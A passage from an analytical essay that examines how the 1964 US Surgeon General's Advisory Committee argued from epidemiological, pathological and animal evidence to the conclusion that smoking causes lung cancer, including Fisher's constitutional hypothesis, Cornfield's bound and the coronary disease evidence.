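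In a milder version, smokers who did not answer had a death rate 10 per cent higher than smokers who did, and the corrected ratio was 1.48. The Committee considered both versions more extreme than the evidence suggested. It could check this in the US veterans study, because some men who ignored the first questionnaire in 1954 had answered a second one in 1957. Among non-smokers, these late responders had a death rate in 1958 that was 35 per cent higher than that of the men who had answered promptly, while among smokers the difference was 18 per cent. Berkson was right about the direction of the bias, but it was smaller than in the Committee's extreme version, in which the non-smokers' rate was 86 per cent higher.

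The same steps reduce a mortality ratio of 10 to about 7.4 under the milder assumption and about 5.6 under the extreme one. The Committee's summary used the milder assumption and rounded the difference to a possible overestimate of 3. Giving the extreme figure too would have been more cautious, but a ratio of 5.6 would still be very large.

To explain the whole link with lung cancer, the bias would have to turn a true ratio of 1 into an apparent ratio of 10. Suppose again that the smokers who did not answer had the same death rate as those who did. The non-smokers who did not answer would then have to die of lung cancer at about 32 times the rate of the non-smokers who answered, and more than three times the rate of the smokers. The data on late responders showed no difference nearly this large.

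Timing also counts against the explanation. Bias from sick people staying out of a study should be greatest in its early years and then fade. But in several of the studies, the association between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger over time, according to *Cancer*.

The calculation did weaken some of the Committee's other findings. For a large group of miscellaneous causes, there were 10,789 deaths compared with 8,241 expected, a ratio of 1.31. The Committee accepted that non-response alone might produce a ratio of 1.3. These causes made up about a quarter of the extra deaths among cigarette smokers, so the bias mattered a good deal for estimating the total harm of smoking, though it could not explain the excess of lung cancer.

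### Pairs of similar men

Smokers and non-smokers may also differ in ways that affect their health. Most of the prospective studies had recorded little about the men beyond their age, their smoking and whether they lived in a town. Hammond's 25-state study was the exception, recording more than 20 other characteristics, including education, religion, alcohol, fried food, exercise and how long the men's parents had lived.

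The Committee compared non-smokers with men who smoked more than a pack a day and inhaled at least moderately, separately within groups of similar men, such as those with long-lived parents. For deaths from all causes, the mortality ratio was 1.99 among men with long-lived parents and 2.30 among those without. The lowest of the 71 ratios was 1.57, for men who had already had a serious disease.

These comparisons dealt with one characteristic at a time. Smokers might differ from non-smokers in several ways at once, so Hammond also paired each cigarette smoker with a non-smoker who resembled him in height, education, religion, drinking habits, exposure to hazards at work, and town or country residence. Over 22 months, 1.64 per cent of the smokers and 0.88 per cent of the non-smokers died, a ratio of about 1.86. Without this matching, the ratio in the same study was 1.83 for men who smoked only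 cigarettes, so differences in these characteristics explained very little of the smokers' higher death rate.

LeMaistre and colleagues quote a historian who says that Hammond matched about 37,000 pairs on two dozen factors. The Committee's chapter lists only the six above, which is the safer description of what the members had when they reached their verdict. Hammond also compared the pairs on deaths from all causes, not lung cancer in particular.

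The Committee pointed out that a third factor could make the association between smoking and death disappear only if it was more closely correlated with each of them than they were with each other. Suppose smoking and death have a correlation of 0.3, and a third factor has a correlation of 0.5 with each. In a simple linear model, that factor would produce a correlation between smoking and death of 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25, which is not quite enough to explain the 0.3. None of the characteristics Hammond had measured came close to explaining the association. But he could not measure an unknown inherited trait, so the constitutional hypothesis needed a separate answer.

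### Damaged cells in smokers' airways

Population studies could not show what smoke did inside the lungs. Oscar Auerbach, a pathologist at a veterans' hospital in New Jersey, had studied this in tissue from the windpipes and bronchial tubes of 402 men. Of these, 65 had never smoked regularly and 63 had died of lung cancer. The study was blind, meaning that whoever examined the slides did not know which men had smoked.

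The lining of a healthy airway has tiny hairs called cilia. Auerbach looked for missing cilia, extra layers of cells, and cells with abnormal nuclei. All three were more common in men who smoked more. In the most severe damage short of invasive cancer, the cilia were missing and there were at least five layers of cells, all abnormal. He never found this in men who had not smoked regularly. It appeared in 4.3 per cent of slides from men who smoked one to two packs a day, 11.4 per cent from those who smoked more, and 14.3 per cent from men who had died of lung cancer.

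He also studied 72 men who had smoked for at least ten years and quit at least five years before they died. They had less damage than men who were still smoking. In 43 of the 72 he found cells with disintegrating nuclei, which he did not find in current smokers or non-smokers. This suggests that the lining can partly recover after a person stops smoking.

Auerbach presented his work at the Toronto meeting of 26 May 1963. The Committee usually kept no detailed record of its discussions, but this time it hired stenographers, and LeMaistre and colleagues quote the transcript at length. Burdette asked how many non-smokers had the severe changes, and Auerbach said none. Farber asked whether ordinary irritation could produce the same changes in animals. Marvin Kuschner, a pathologist at New York University, replied that isolated abnormal cells could appear while an injury healed, but that he had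 seen the same five layers of abnormal cells in animals exposed to carcinogens and not in his unexposed animals. Farber, Furth and Hamill then arranged to visit Auerbach's laboratory to examine the evidence.

LeMaistre and his co-authors write that Auerbach had shown the whole sequence from the first damaged cells to a fully developed cancer. In 1964 the Committee concluded more cautiously that some of the advanced changes were "probably premalignant". The caution was justified, because a slide shows tissue at a single moment. Auerbach could arrange slides from different men in a plausible order, but he could not watch a patch of abnormal cells become a tumour in one man. Milder changes were also common in women who had never smoked but had died with pneumonia. His work made it much easier to see how smoking could cause cancer, but did not prove that smoking causes it.

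### Animals that breathed smoke

The animal experiments were the weakest part of the evidence. Mice that inhaled smoke developed bronchitis and some abnormal cells, but not the kind of lung cancer people usually get. The changes went away when the exposure stopped.

Putting tobacco tar directly into animals' airways was hardly more successful. One team painted it on the windpipes of 137 dogs three to five times a week and reported invasive cancer in one dog and early cancers that had not spread in three. Nobody had yet confirmed the result, and the Committee called it only a possible exception to the general failure to produce lung cancer in animals.

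Researchers could give animals lung cancer in other ways. Beryllium compounds caused it in rats and monkeys, radioactive substances caused it in rats and mice, and some of the hydrocarbons in tobacco tar caused it when researchers placed them directly in the lung. One of these hydrocarbons was the benzopyrene that Shubik had combined with iron oxide dust in hamsters. The Committee therefore knew that smoke contained substances that could cause lung cancer, at least in animals and at doses unlike a smoker's.

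The failure to produce tumours in animals with smoke itself was still a gap in the evidence. It would have been more damaging if the animals had been known to respond to inhaled carcinogens much as people do, but nobody had established which animal did. At Toronto, after three hours of discussion about how to produce tumours in animals, the session's chairman, Norton Nelson, said that researchers had only "a very limited understanding" of how tumours developed. The population studies were much better evidence of how smoke affects human lungs.

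### The people the studies missed

The largest gap in that evidence concerned women. The Legion study and Hammond's 25-state study had both enrolled many women, but neither had produced results for them by the time the Committee finished, so its figures for women came from retrospective studies. In one, Haenszel estimated a relative risk of 2.5 for women who smoked up to a pack a day and 10.8 for those who smoked more. That is a strong association, but the Committee could not check it against studies that followed women forward in time, as it could for men.

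The men in the prospective studies were not typical of American men. The nine-state study included only white men, and the US veterans came mainly from the middle and upper classes. The Committee admitted that applying the results to other groups required "an element of unverifiable judgment". It had little reason to think that smoking was safe for poorer men or men of other races, but it had much less evidence about how large their risk was.

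## How did the Committee get from association to cause?

The Committee used about eighteen pages of *Cancer* to argue from its evidence to the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. It first defended the association against critics who attributed it to poor methods. Then it applied its five criteria and considered Ronald Fisher's theory that heredity explained both the smoking and the cancer. The argument is very strong on the size of the risk, but the discussion of specificity adds almost nothing to it.

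### Was the association real?

Patients who exaggerated their past smoking could have created a false association in the retrospective studies. In at least one study, however, interviewers took the smoking histories before the cancer was diagnosed. Doll and Hill had also interviewed patients whose doctors wrongly believed they had lung cancer. If a diagnosis of lung cancer led people to exaggerate, these patients should have exaggerated too, but they reported smoking about as much as the comparison group. This is the best evidence against faulty recall, because it separates the effect of being diagnosed from the effect of having the disease. Several studies also found more heavy smokers among patients with epidermoid cancer than among those with adenocarcinoma, another type of lung cancer. Exaggeration is unlikely to explain this difference, since patients had little reason to adjust their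 answers to the type of tumour.

Wrong diagnoses were more likely to hide the association than to create it. Suppose lung cancer kills 100 per 100,000 smokers and 10 per 100,000 non-smokers. If doctors also mistake 10 deaths per 100,000 from an unrelated disease for lung cancer in each group, the relative risk falls from 10 to 5.5. Hammond and Horn's results fit this pattern, since their relative risk was higher for confirmed cases than for doubtful ones.

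Critics had also questioned how the investigators chose people to study. Joseph Berkson suggested that smokers with lung cancer might be more likely to go to hospital than non-smokers with the same disease. But nearly all lung cancer patients went to hospital, and Berkson conceded that this would make the bias small. Several studies had also covered every case or every death in an area. Another critic noted that if smokers lived longer than non-smokers, a survey on a single day would find too many smokers among the sick. The Committee knew of no evidence that they did, and almost all the studies had collected new cases as doctors diagnosed them.

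The comparison groups often included patients with other diseases. The prospective studies had since linked several of those diseases to smoking too, so including these patients probably made cigarettes look less dangerous than they were.

The prospective studies might have missed sick people, but that bias should have faded with time, and the association did not weaken. In the study of US veterans, the mortality ratio for lung cancer was 9.9 after three years and 12.0 after six. In Hammond's 25-state study, it was 9.0 after 10.5 months and 9.6 after 22 months. Critics could still find a flaw in any one study, but the two designs had different flaws. Neither faulty memories in the retrospective studies nor sick men ignoring the questionnaire in the prospective ones could explain both sets of results.

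### Consistency and strength

All 29 retrospective studies and all seven prospective ones had found the association between smoking and lung cancer. Critics had found different faults in different studies, so the Committee reasoned that no single fault was likely to explain all the results.

The Committee dismissed two studies of tobacco workers, who smoked heavily but did not have unusually high death rates. Parascandola and colleagues report that the American Tobacco Company had conducted both. The investigators had compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to be hired, and had not compared smokers with non-smokers inside the factories.

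The Committee was right to set these studies aside. Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten, and that 80 per cent of the workers smoke, compared with 60 per cent of all men. The workers' lung cancer rate would then be only 28 per cent above the general rate, because most men smoke too. Hiring healthy men could easily hide a difference that small. The Committee gave these methodological reasons and did not mention who had paid for the research.

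The Committee was less careful when it called the relative risks "remarkably close in magnitude". The ratios in the seven prospective studies ran from 4.9 to 20.2. Parascandola and colleagues later calculated a combined estimate of 5.4 for the retrospective studies, but the individual estimates ran from 0.8 to 35.4. Nearly all the studies found much more lung cancer among smokers, but the size of the increase varied widely.

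The Committee acknowledged that a bias shared by every study would also produce consistent results. The only such bias the members could imagine was a trait, inherited or acquired early in life, that led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. The consistency of the results was therefore evidence against ordinary errors in the studies, but not against Fisher's hypothesis that smoking and cancer had a common cause.

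To judge the strength of the association, the Committee estimated that average cigarette smokers had nine to ten times the non-smokers' risk of lung cancer, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. The risk also rose with the amount smoked in every prospective study that reported it. This was the strongest step in the argument, because another cause would need an extraordinarily large effect to produce ratios of this size. However, the Committee counted the rise with dose twice, under strength and again under coherence.

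### Specificity, the weakest criterion

Specificity can mean that an exposure causes only one disease, or that a disease has only one cause. The Committee began with the second meaning and asked how well a case of lung cancer predicts that the patient smoked. It noted that a pathologist who sees the typical damage of tuberculosis in a lung can be almost certain of finding the tuberculosis bacillus, but a doctor whose patient has a stiff neck, fever and vomiting can be much less sure of finding polio virus, because several other microbes cause the same symptoms. By this standard lung cancer was fairly specific to smoking, since most of the patients smoked.

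Berkson's objection concerned the other meaning. He asked sarcastically, "what disease does cigarette smoking not cause?" *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (Poole, 2010) reprints the figures behind this question, which come from Hammond and Horn's study. The rates are yearly deaths per 100,000 men.

| Cause of death | Smokers | Non-smokers | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 104 | 10 | 10.7 | 94 |
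| Coronary artery disease | 879 | 516 | 1.7 | 363 |
| Cancers of the digestive system | 122 | 90 | 1.4 | 32 |
| Strokes and similar conditions | 145 | 112 | 1.3 | 33 |
| Accidents, violence and suicide | 95 | 101 | 0.9 | −6 |

Lung cancer stands out when smokers' and nonsmokers' death rates are compared as ratios, but not when they are compared as differences, because smokers had almost four times as many extra deaths from coronary disease as from lung cancer. The Committee used ratios, as Cornfield and his co-authors had recommended in 1959, so it could reply to Berkson that smoking had a special connection with lung cancer. But this reply repeats the argument from strength. Alberg and colleagues also observe that the Committee's discussion of specificity relied heavily on the strength of the association.

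The members also replied that tobacco smoke is a mixture, so it could easily cause several diseases, and that even a pure substance can act on several organs. Both statements are true, but they are reasons to drop the criterion, not to think that smoking met it. A better reply was that smokers' death rates were not higher for every cause. If smokers had simply been frailer or more reckless than non-smokers, one might expect them to die more often in accidents too, and in Hammond and Horn's study they did not.

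Poole thinks Berkson reasoned correctly that either the prospective studies had a serious flaw or smoking caused many diseases, but drew the wrong conclusion. Later research showed that smoking does cause many diseases. The Committee concluded that the association with lung cancer was highly specific. It would have done better to say that specificity was a poor guide to causation for an agent like smoke. Cancer epidemiologists have largely come to agree. According to *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* (2009), they usually rely on consistency, strength, dose and biological plausibility, and leave specificity out.

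### An error in the percentages

The Committee supported its case for specificity with arithmetic that readers could easily misunderstand. It wrote that about 90 per cent of lung cancer deaths in men were "associated with" cigarette smoking, compared with 61 to 64 per cent of deaths from coronary heart disease. It did not explain how it calculated these figures, but they match a formula. If half the population smokes and smokers' relative risk of dying from a disease is r, smokers' share of deaths from that disease is r ÷ (1 + r). For a relative risk of 9, this is 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent. For 1.6 and 1.8, the ends of the Committee's range for coronary disease, it is about 62 and 64 per cent.

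This is the share of deaths that occur among smokers, not the share that smoking causes, because some of these smokers would have died of the disease anyway. The table assumes equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, so subtracting the deaths that smokers would have had at non-smokers' rates gives (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1) as the share due to smoking.

| Disease | Relative risk | Deaths among non-smokers | Deaths among smokers | Share among smokers | Share due to smoking |
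|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 9 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 80% |
| Coronary disease | 1.7 | 100 | 170 | 63% | 26% |
| A disease unrelated to smoking | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0% |

The Committee's figure is a poor measure of harm, as the last row shows. Even if smoking had no effect on a disease, half of the deaths from that disease would be "associated with" smoking.

The assumption that half of men smoked was also too low. A 1955 survey that the Committee cited elsewhere in the chapter found that 65 per cent of American men smoked cigarettes. If the whole association were causal, that figure and a relative risk of 9 to 10 would mean that smoking caused about 84 or 85 per cent of men's lung cancer.

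The Committee made a plainer slip on the same page when it described relative risks of 9 to 10 as an excess of 900 to 1,000 per cent. The correct excess is 800 to 900 per cent, because a smoker with nine times the risk has the non-smoker's risk plus eight times that amount. The Committee had calculated the excess correctly for coronary disease, where it gave ratios of 1.6 to 1.8 as an excess of 60 to 80 per cent.

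The verdict does not depend on these percentages. The Committee calculated them from the relative risks, so correcting them leaves the evidence unchanged. The correction strengthens the Committee's case, because the gap between 80 and 26 per cent is much wider than the gap between 90 and 63. Still, it is surprising that ten scientists who had agreed to every word missed the mistake, and an opponent could have used it to embarrass them.

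### Did the smoking come first?

Most men who smoked had started in their late teens, and lung cancer usually appeared decades later. The Committee said only that this seemed to satisfy the temporal criterion "at least superficially". It had in mind the nineteenth-century pathologist Julius Cohnheim's idea that tumours grow from abnormal cells already present early in life. If so, a cancer diagnosed at 60 might have begun before the patient's first cigarette.

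Fisher had suggested a version of this in a 1957 letter, reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959). He proposed that early cancer, or an inflammation that preceded it, might irritate people's lungs and lead them to smoke. The Committee answered that nobody had found evidence that cancer started before the smoking. Nobody could detect such early changes in a living teenager, so the lack of evidence didn't refute Fisher's idea. But for the idea to be right, the irritation would have to begin at about 18 in a large share of all men, most of whom never developed the disease, and it would have to be worse in those who later smoked more. The Committee could have made this argument more firmly than it did.

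### Did the other facts fit?

Parascandola and colleagues found that the Committee devoted more of its discussion to coherence than to any other criterion, and that coherence and strength of association seem to have carried the most weight. To judge coherence, the Committee asked whether smoking could explain who got lung cancer, where and when.

Doll had compared lung cancer death rates among men in eleven countries in 1950 with cigarette consumption per head in 1930. The correlation was fairly high, at 0.73, but fewer American men died of lung cancer than their consumption predicted. The Committee thought this might be partly because Americans smoked less of each cigarette, leaving butts about 31 millimetres long, compared with 19 millimetres for the British. The Dutch also smoked their cigarettes nearly to the end but had less lung cancer than the British, perhaps because they smoked far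 fewer cigarettes. These explanations are plausible, but the Committee found them after seeing the figures. The comparison also did not adjust for other differences between the countries, such as air pollution.

Fisher wrote that over fifty years smoking had increased greatly among women and little among men, yet lung cancer had risen faster in men. He therefore called the theory that increased smoking had caused the rise in lung cancer "not even tenable".

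He had not allowed for the delay between smoking and disease. American women did not take up cigarettes in large numbers until the 1920s and 1930s. Among people aged 65 and over in 1955 who had ever smoked, women had typically started at about 40 and men at about 19. Two-thirds of women had never smoked, compared with 23 per cent of men. When researchers adjusted for differences in smoking, the excess of lung cancer deaths among men fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold. A small difference remained among people who had never smoked, so the Committee accepted that something else also affected the sexes differently.

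The comparison of town and country was a better test, because it could easily have produced evidence against the case that cigarettes were to blame. City dwellers had more lung cancer, and some researchers blamed polluted air. In England and North Wales, the British statistician Percy Stocks found that among people who had never smoked, the lung cancer death rate was 2.3 times as high in towns as in the country, but he found no difference among heavy smokers. In a South African study, a man's country of origin at most doubled his risk, while heavier smoking multiplied it by 3 to 20 among men from the same country. Town life probably did some harm, but it could not explain the much larger difference between smokers and non-smokers.

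Other facts fitted less well. Poorer people had more lung cancer. They also tended to smoke more, but the Committee admitted that the difference in smoking looked too small to explain the difference in cancer. Cancer of the larynx had hardly increased while cigarette sales rose sharply, even though smoke passes through the larynx on its way to the lungs. The Committee suggested that as people took up cigarettes, they had given up pipes and cigars, which also affected the larynx. It added that workers who inhaled chromate dust often got lung cancer but rarely cancer of the larynx, so the two organs might differ in susceptibility.

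Coherence is a hard test to fail, because a committee that can explain each awkward fact separately will rarely find one that contradicts its theory. The Committee reported the awkward facts openly, so readers could judge whether it had explained away too many.

### Fisher's common cause

The constitutional hypothesis was the most serious alternative because it could explain why so many different studies agreed. Fisher had done much to invent modern statistics and had held the chair of genetics at Cambridge. The tobacco industry funded him, as Alberg and colleagues note, but that does not affect whether his argument was valid. In his 1957 letters, he complained that researchers had stopped looking for other explanations before ruling them out, but he did not claim to know that smoking was harmless.

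He tried to show that his own explanation was possible by studying twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other brothers and sisters. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958), he compared the smoking habits of German male twins. Their habits were distinctly different in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24 per cent) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (about half).

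A writer in the *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher replied within weeks in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), using data, mostly on women, from Eliot Slater of the Maudsley Hospital in London. Of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, 23 had similar smoking habits, compared with 21 of 26 pairs who had grown up together. This was a good answer, although with so few pairs Fisher could have missed a modest effect of copying.

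The twin data supported only half of his theory, by suggesting that heredity influences whether people smoke. The theory also required the same genes to cause lung cancer, and the Committee pointed out that nobody had adequate records of cancer in twins whose smoking habits were known. A study of smoking habits also could not show that smoking was harmless.

A proper test would have used identical twins who differed in their smoking. Suppose researchers had followed 1,000 pairs in which one twin smoked heavily and the other had never smoked. At the death rates found among British physicians, about 17 of the smokers and perhaps one of the non-smokers would die of lung cancer within ten years. If heredity were the whole explanation, about equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers would die of it, because twins in each pair share the same genes. Fisher's German data had only 12 pairs whose smoking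 clearly differed, and in some of those both twins smoked, but different kinds of tobacco.

Without such a study, the Committee argued from what was already known. Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and human genes could not have changed so fast in so many countries at once. Fisher had an answer to this, because he had never claimed that heredity explained the rise. Heredity might explain why smokers got more lung cancer than non-smokers, while something else explained why everyone got more than before.

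The Committee replied that the unknown new factor would have to be as closely related to lung cancer as cigarettes were, and also closely related to cigarette consumption. This was slightly too strong, because a pollutant that everybody breathed could have caused the rise, and people with Fisher's trait might have been especially sensitive to it. But this explanation needs both an undiscovered pollutant and an undiscovered trait, whereas cigarettes explain both the rise and the difference between smokers and non-smokers.

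The evidence on people who quit smoking was another problem for Fisher's theory. They had less lung cancer than those who continued, and their risk was lower the longer they had been off cigarettes. Fisher thought this merely restated the original association, because people choose whether to quit, and men able to give up cigarettes might have been less prone to cancer all along. The Committee conceded that the ability to quit might be partly genetic. The effect of time is harder to explain this way. A man's genes are the same ten years after his last cigarette as after one, so Fisher would need a trait that determined when people quit as well as whether they did. Researchers could have tested this better by following the same quitters for many years to see whether their risk kept falling.

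The Committee also used the fact that different kinds of tobacco were associated with different cancers. Pipe and cigar smoking had a stronger association with cancers of the mouth and larynx than with lung cancer. If heredity explained these associations, one inherited constitution would have to make people smoke cigarettes and get lung cancer, and another would have to make them use tobacco of any kind and get cancer of the mouth or larynx. Fisher thought the same fact supported his theory, because he found it odd that the "stronger fumes" of pipes should be less dangerous. But Hammond had found that about 93 per cent of men who smoked cigarettes inhaled, while pipe and cigar smokers rarely did, which would explain the difference without assuming any additional genes.

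Fisher's best evidence was Doll and Hill's early finding about inhaling. He said that anyone who believed cigarettes caused lung cancer should also believe that inhaling protected against it. The Committee could not fully explain this finding, but four later studies had contradicted it.

None of these replies proves that a common inherited cause is impossible. Fisher could defend the idea against each one by adding an assumption, and the case against him is that he needed so many. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, compares this kind of reasoning with a statistical tool called the Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely a fact would be if smoking caused the disease than if it did not. Someone who starts at even odds and judges each of three independent facts to be five times more likely if smoking is the cause would reach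 odds of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1, in favour of smoking.

In his remark about quitters, Fisher denied that these facts are independent. If the lower risk in quitters and the higher risk in heavy smokers only repeat the original association, nobody should multiply their probabilities together. He was partly right, but a critic still had to explain the rise in lung cancer over time and the cancers caused by pipes separately.

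The Committee conceded more to Fisher in its passages on genetics than in those on epidemiology, which may reflect the quarrel between Burdette and Schuman. The genetics passages end with a compromise that both men could accept: something inherited or acquired early in life may lead people to smoke, and the smoke then acts directly on the lining of the airways to cause cancer in those who are susceptible. The Committee thus accepted all of Fisher's findings from twins but not what he inferred from them.

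### How strong would a rival cause have to be?

The best answer to Fisher was a mathematical argument that Cornfield and his co-authors had published in 1959. It works even if the rival cause is unknown. The Committee used the result in a single sentence but did not show the derivation.

Suppose smoking is harmless and some factor X causes the extra lung cancer. X multiplies a person's risk by k. A share p₁ of smokers have it, and a share p₀ of non-smokers. If people without X have a risk of 1, the average risk among smokers is 1 + p₁(k − 1), and among non-smokers it is 1 + p₀(k − 1). The relative risk that researchers would observe, R, is the first of these divided by the second:

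R = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

If a = p₀(k − 1), the top of the fraction is 1 + a(p₁/p₀) and the bottom is 1 + a. The result is a weighted average of 1 and p₁/p₀, so it is smaller than p₁/p₀ whenever X is more common among smokers. To produce an observed relative risk of 9, therefore, X must be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, however dangerous it is.

For example, suppose that lung cancer kills 10 per 100,000 people without X and 200 per 100,000 people with it, and that 90 per cent of smokers but only 5 per cent of non-smokers have X. Among 100,000 smokers, 181 would die, 180 with X and one without it. Among 100,000 non-smokers, 19.5 would die, 10 with X and 9.5 without it. Dividing 181 by 19.5 gives a relative risk of about 9.3. For X alone to produce this ninefold risk, it had to be 18 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiply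 the risk of lung cancer by 20.

X must also raise the risk of lung cancer at least as much as smoking appears to, because R could not exceed k even if every smoker had X and no non-smoker did. Poole found that Cornfield and his colleagues had proved only the condition on how common X must be. Others later proved this second condition, although many writers credit Cornfield and his colleagues with both proofs.

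Later work made the requirement stricter. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, applied a newer formula to Hammond and Horn's relative risk of 10.7. X's links to smoking (measured by comparing people's odds of smoking) and to cancer must both be at least 10.7, and the stronger link must be at least about 41. These minimums also hold for a gene with three forms, which answers the objection that heredity is more complicated than having or lacking a single trait.

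The Committee reported that nobody had found a factor nearly as common among smokers as the argument required. For example, Lilienfeld had asked people whether they ever felt like smashing things for no good reason. Among 903 smokers, 18 answered "very often", compared with 7 of 903 non-smokers. This urge was therefore 2.6 times as common among smokers, far too little to explain a ninefold risk of lung cancer. It is harder to rule out as an explanation of the 1.7-fold risk of coronary disease.

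The same reasoning ruled out most other known risks as explanations for the association. Researchers had linked lung cancer to coffee, alcohol, beer and poor nutrition, but none more than doubled the risk. A factor that doubles the risk can never make smokers' risk more than twice that of non-smokers, even if all smokers have it and no non-smokers do.

The bound has two limitations. It applies only to a rival explanation that accounts for the whole association, so another factor could still explain part of it, and smoking could be less dangerous than it looks. The bound also assumes that the observed relative risk is accurate. Under the Committee's most extreme assumption about men who did not answer questionnaires, a ratio of 10 falls to about 5.6. X would then have to be only 5.6 times as common among smokers, though nobody had found a factor like that either.

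### The verdict

The Committee did not think cigarettes were the only cause of lung cancer. In most of the studies, about 10 per cent of patients were non-smokers, and Doll had estimated 20 per cent. Nickel refinery workers had five times the usual risk, and exposure to mustard gas seemed to double it. Investigators of industrial hazards had not asked about smoking, so nobody could tell how much cigarettes had contributed to those cases. But too few people worked in such jobs to explain the rise of lung cancer in the whole population.

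Air pollution was harder to dismiss. In unpublished work on Belfast, Stocks had found that the death rates were consistent with pollution causing about a third of men's lung cancer deaths and cigarettes causing the rest. The Committee treated his analysis as a method for future research rather than as proof.

The Committee concluded that, for men, "Cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer" and that the magnitude of this effect "far outweighs all other factors". The first statement follows from the evidence, above all from the size of the relative risk and the lack of any rival explanation that could account for it. The second is reasonable for American men as a group, but it goes further than the evidence for places like Belfast, and it would not necessarily hold for a nickel worker who smoked lightly. It is also close to Burney's position in 1959.

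The members also concluded that the risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked each day and the years of smoking, and that quitting reduced it. Pipe and cigar smokers, taken together, had a higher risk than non-smokers but a much lower one than cigarette smokers. There was too little evidence to judge pipes and cigars separately.

For women, the Committee said only that the data, "though less extensive, point in the same direction". It had no results for women from the prospective studies, so it was cautious and did not say that smoking caused lung cancer in women. But this is somewhat inconsistent with its argument from coherence, in which it explained women's lower death rate by the fact that they smoked less and had started later. That explanation works only if cigarettes cause lung cancer in women too.

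## Where did the Committee hold back, and was it right to?

The Committee named smoking as a cause of only four diseases: lung cancer and cancer of the larynx in men, chronic bronchitis, and cancer of the lip in pipe smokers. For most other conditions, it reported an association but did not decide whether smoking was the cause. A panel of this kind can err by blaming a harmless exposure or by failing to blame a harmful one.

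The table compares the wording of the Public Health Service's 1964 report with the conclusions of later Surgeons General, most of which the CDC collected in a 2004 review.

| Condition | Wording in 1964 | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer in women | The data "point in the same direction" as for men | Causally related, 1968 |
| Chronic bronchitis | Smoking is "the most important of the causes" | "Overwhelmingly most important cause", 1984 |
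| Emphysema | "It has not been established that the relationship is causal" | Most important cause of the group of lung diseases that includes emphysema, 1967 |
| Cancer of the larynx | "A significant factor in the causation", in men | Causally associated in women too, 1980 |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | An association exists, but the data cannot show whether it is causal | A causal factor, 1979; a major cause, 1982 |
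| Cancer of the bladder | The data suggest an association in men, but cannot show whether it is causal | A "contributory factor", 1982; a cause, 1990 |
| Coronary heart disease | "It is not clear that the association has causal significance" | Can contribute to deaths, 1968; causally related, 1979 |
| Nicotine | "An habituation rather than an addiction" | Addictive, 1988 |

A later verdict does not prove that the Committee misjudged the evidence, because it could only use what researchers knew in 1963.

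### Heart disease: many deaths and a small ratio

Coronary heart disease mattered most. In the seven prospective studies, 11,177 cigarette smokers died of it, whereas about 6,431 would have died at non-smokers' rates. The 4,746 extra deaths were 45 per cent of all extra deaths among smokers, and nearly three times the extra deaths from lung cancer. But because the disease was also common among non-smokers, the mortality ratio was only 1.7.

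The evidence was better than one would expect from that ratio. The ratios in the seven studies all fell between 1.5 and 2.0, a much narrower range than for lung cancer. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes and with inhaling, and it was lower in men who had quit. In Hammond's 25-state study the ratio was 3.09 for men in their forties and 1.38 for men in their seventies. Doctors in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Albany, New York, had examined men regularly for years. They pooled their results and found that heavy cigarette smokers had three times as many heart attacks and coronary deaths as non-smokers.

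But a small ratio is easy to explain by something other than smoking. Suppose a harmful trait multiplies the risk of coronary death by four, and 60 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have it. Smokers would then die of coronary disease 1.75 times as often as non-smokers, even if cigarettes had no effect. The Committee's extreme assumption about non-response would also reduce the excess by about half.

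It was also unclear how smoking would cause heart disease. One or two cigarettes raised blood pressure and increased the resting heart rate by 15 to 25 beats a minute, but only briefly. Rats given nicotine for up to a year did not develop diseased arteries. In the Framingham and Albany data, smokers had no more angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) than other men, which was odd if smoking slowly narrowed the arteries. The Committee noted that smoking might instead bring on clots or spasms. In North Dakota, smoking doubled the rate of heart attacks among most men but made no appreciable difference among farmers, although farmers also smoked less.

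The Committee listed high blood pressure, high cholesterol and obesity as other suspected causes, but these did not look like very promising alternatives to smoking either. Surveys had not found more high blood pressure among smokers, and smokers tended to be leaner than non-smokers. Several studies found slightly higher cholesterol in smokers, but others found no difference.

Hammond's matched pairs also suggest that the traits he matched on do not explain smokers' extra coronary deaths, though the Committee did not use them this way. Coronary disease accounted for about half of the extra deaths in his study, so if matching had removed the coronary excess, the ratio of smokers' to nonsmokers' death rates from all causes would have fallen to about 1.4. Instead, it hardly changed. However, he did not match the men on cholesterol or temperament, and some researchers thought that competitive,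 hurried men were prone to both heavy smoking and heart disease.

Given this uncertainty, the Committee formally concluded that the causal significance of the association was not clear. But in its summary, it added that it was "more prudent" to assume that the association was causal "than to suspend judgment until no uncertainty remains". It pointed out that doctors already took measures against high blood pressure, cholesterol and obesity without proof that these caused coronary disease.

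This was sensible advice. Someone who saw only an even chance that the coronary association was causal would still expect cigarettes to account for about 2,370 of the extra coronary deaths, compared with 1,663 extra deaths from lung cancer. On these figures, anyone who put the chance above about 35 per cent would expect smoking to cause more deaths from heart disease than from lung cancer.

The Committee was right not to call the case proven, but "not clear" was too weak for an association this consistent. The second of the four categories in the CDC's 2004 scale, "suggestive but not sufficient", would have fitted well. The Committee was also wrong to leave the advice about prudence out of its formal conclusion. It printed that conclusion in bold type for convenient reference, so anyone who read only the bold type would have seen the doubt but missed the reason to act.

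Later Surgeons General also moved slowly. The 1967 report said the evidence "strongly suggests" that smoking can cause coronary deaths. The 1979 report judged the link causal, but still only "for the purposes of preventive medicine", a qualification that was gone by 2004.

### Emphysema, cirrhosis and women's lungs

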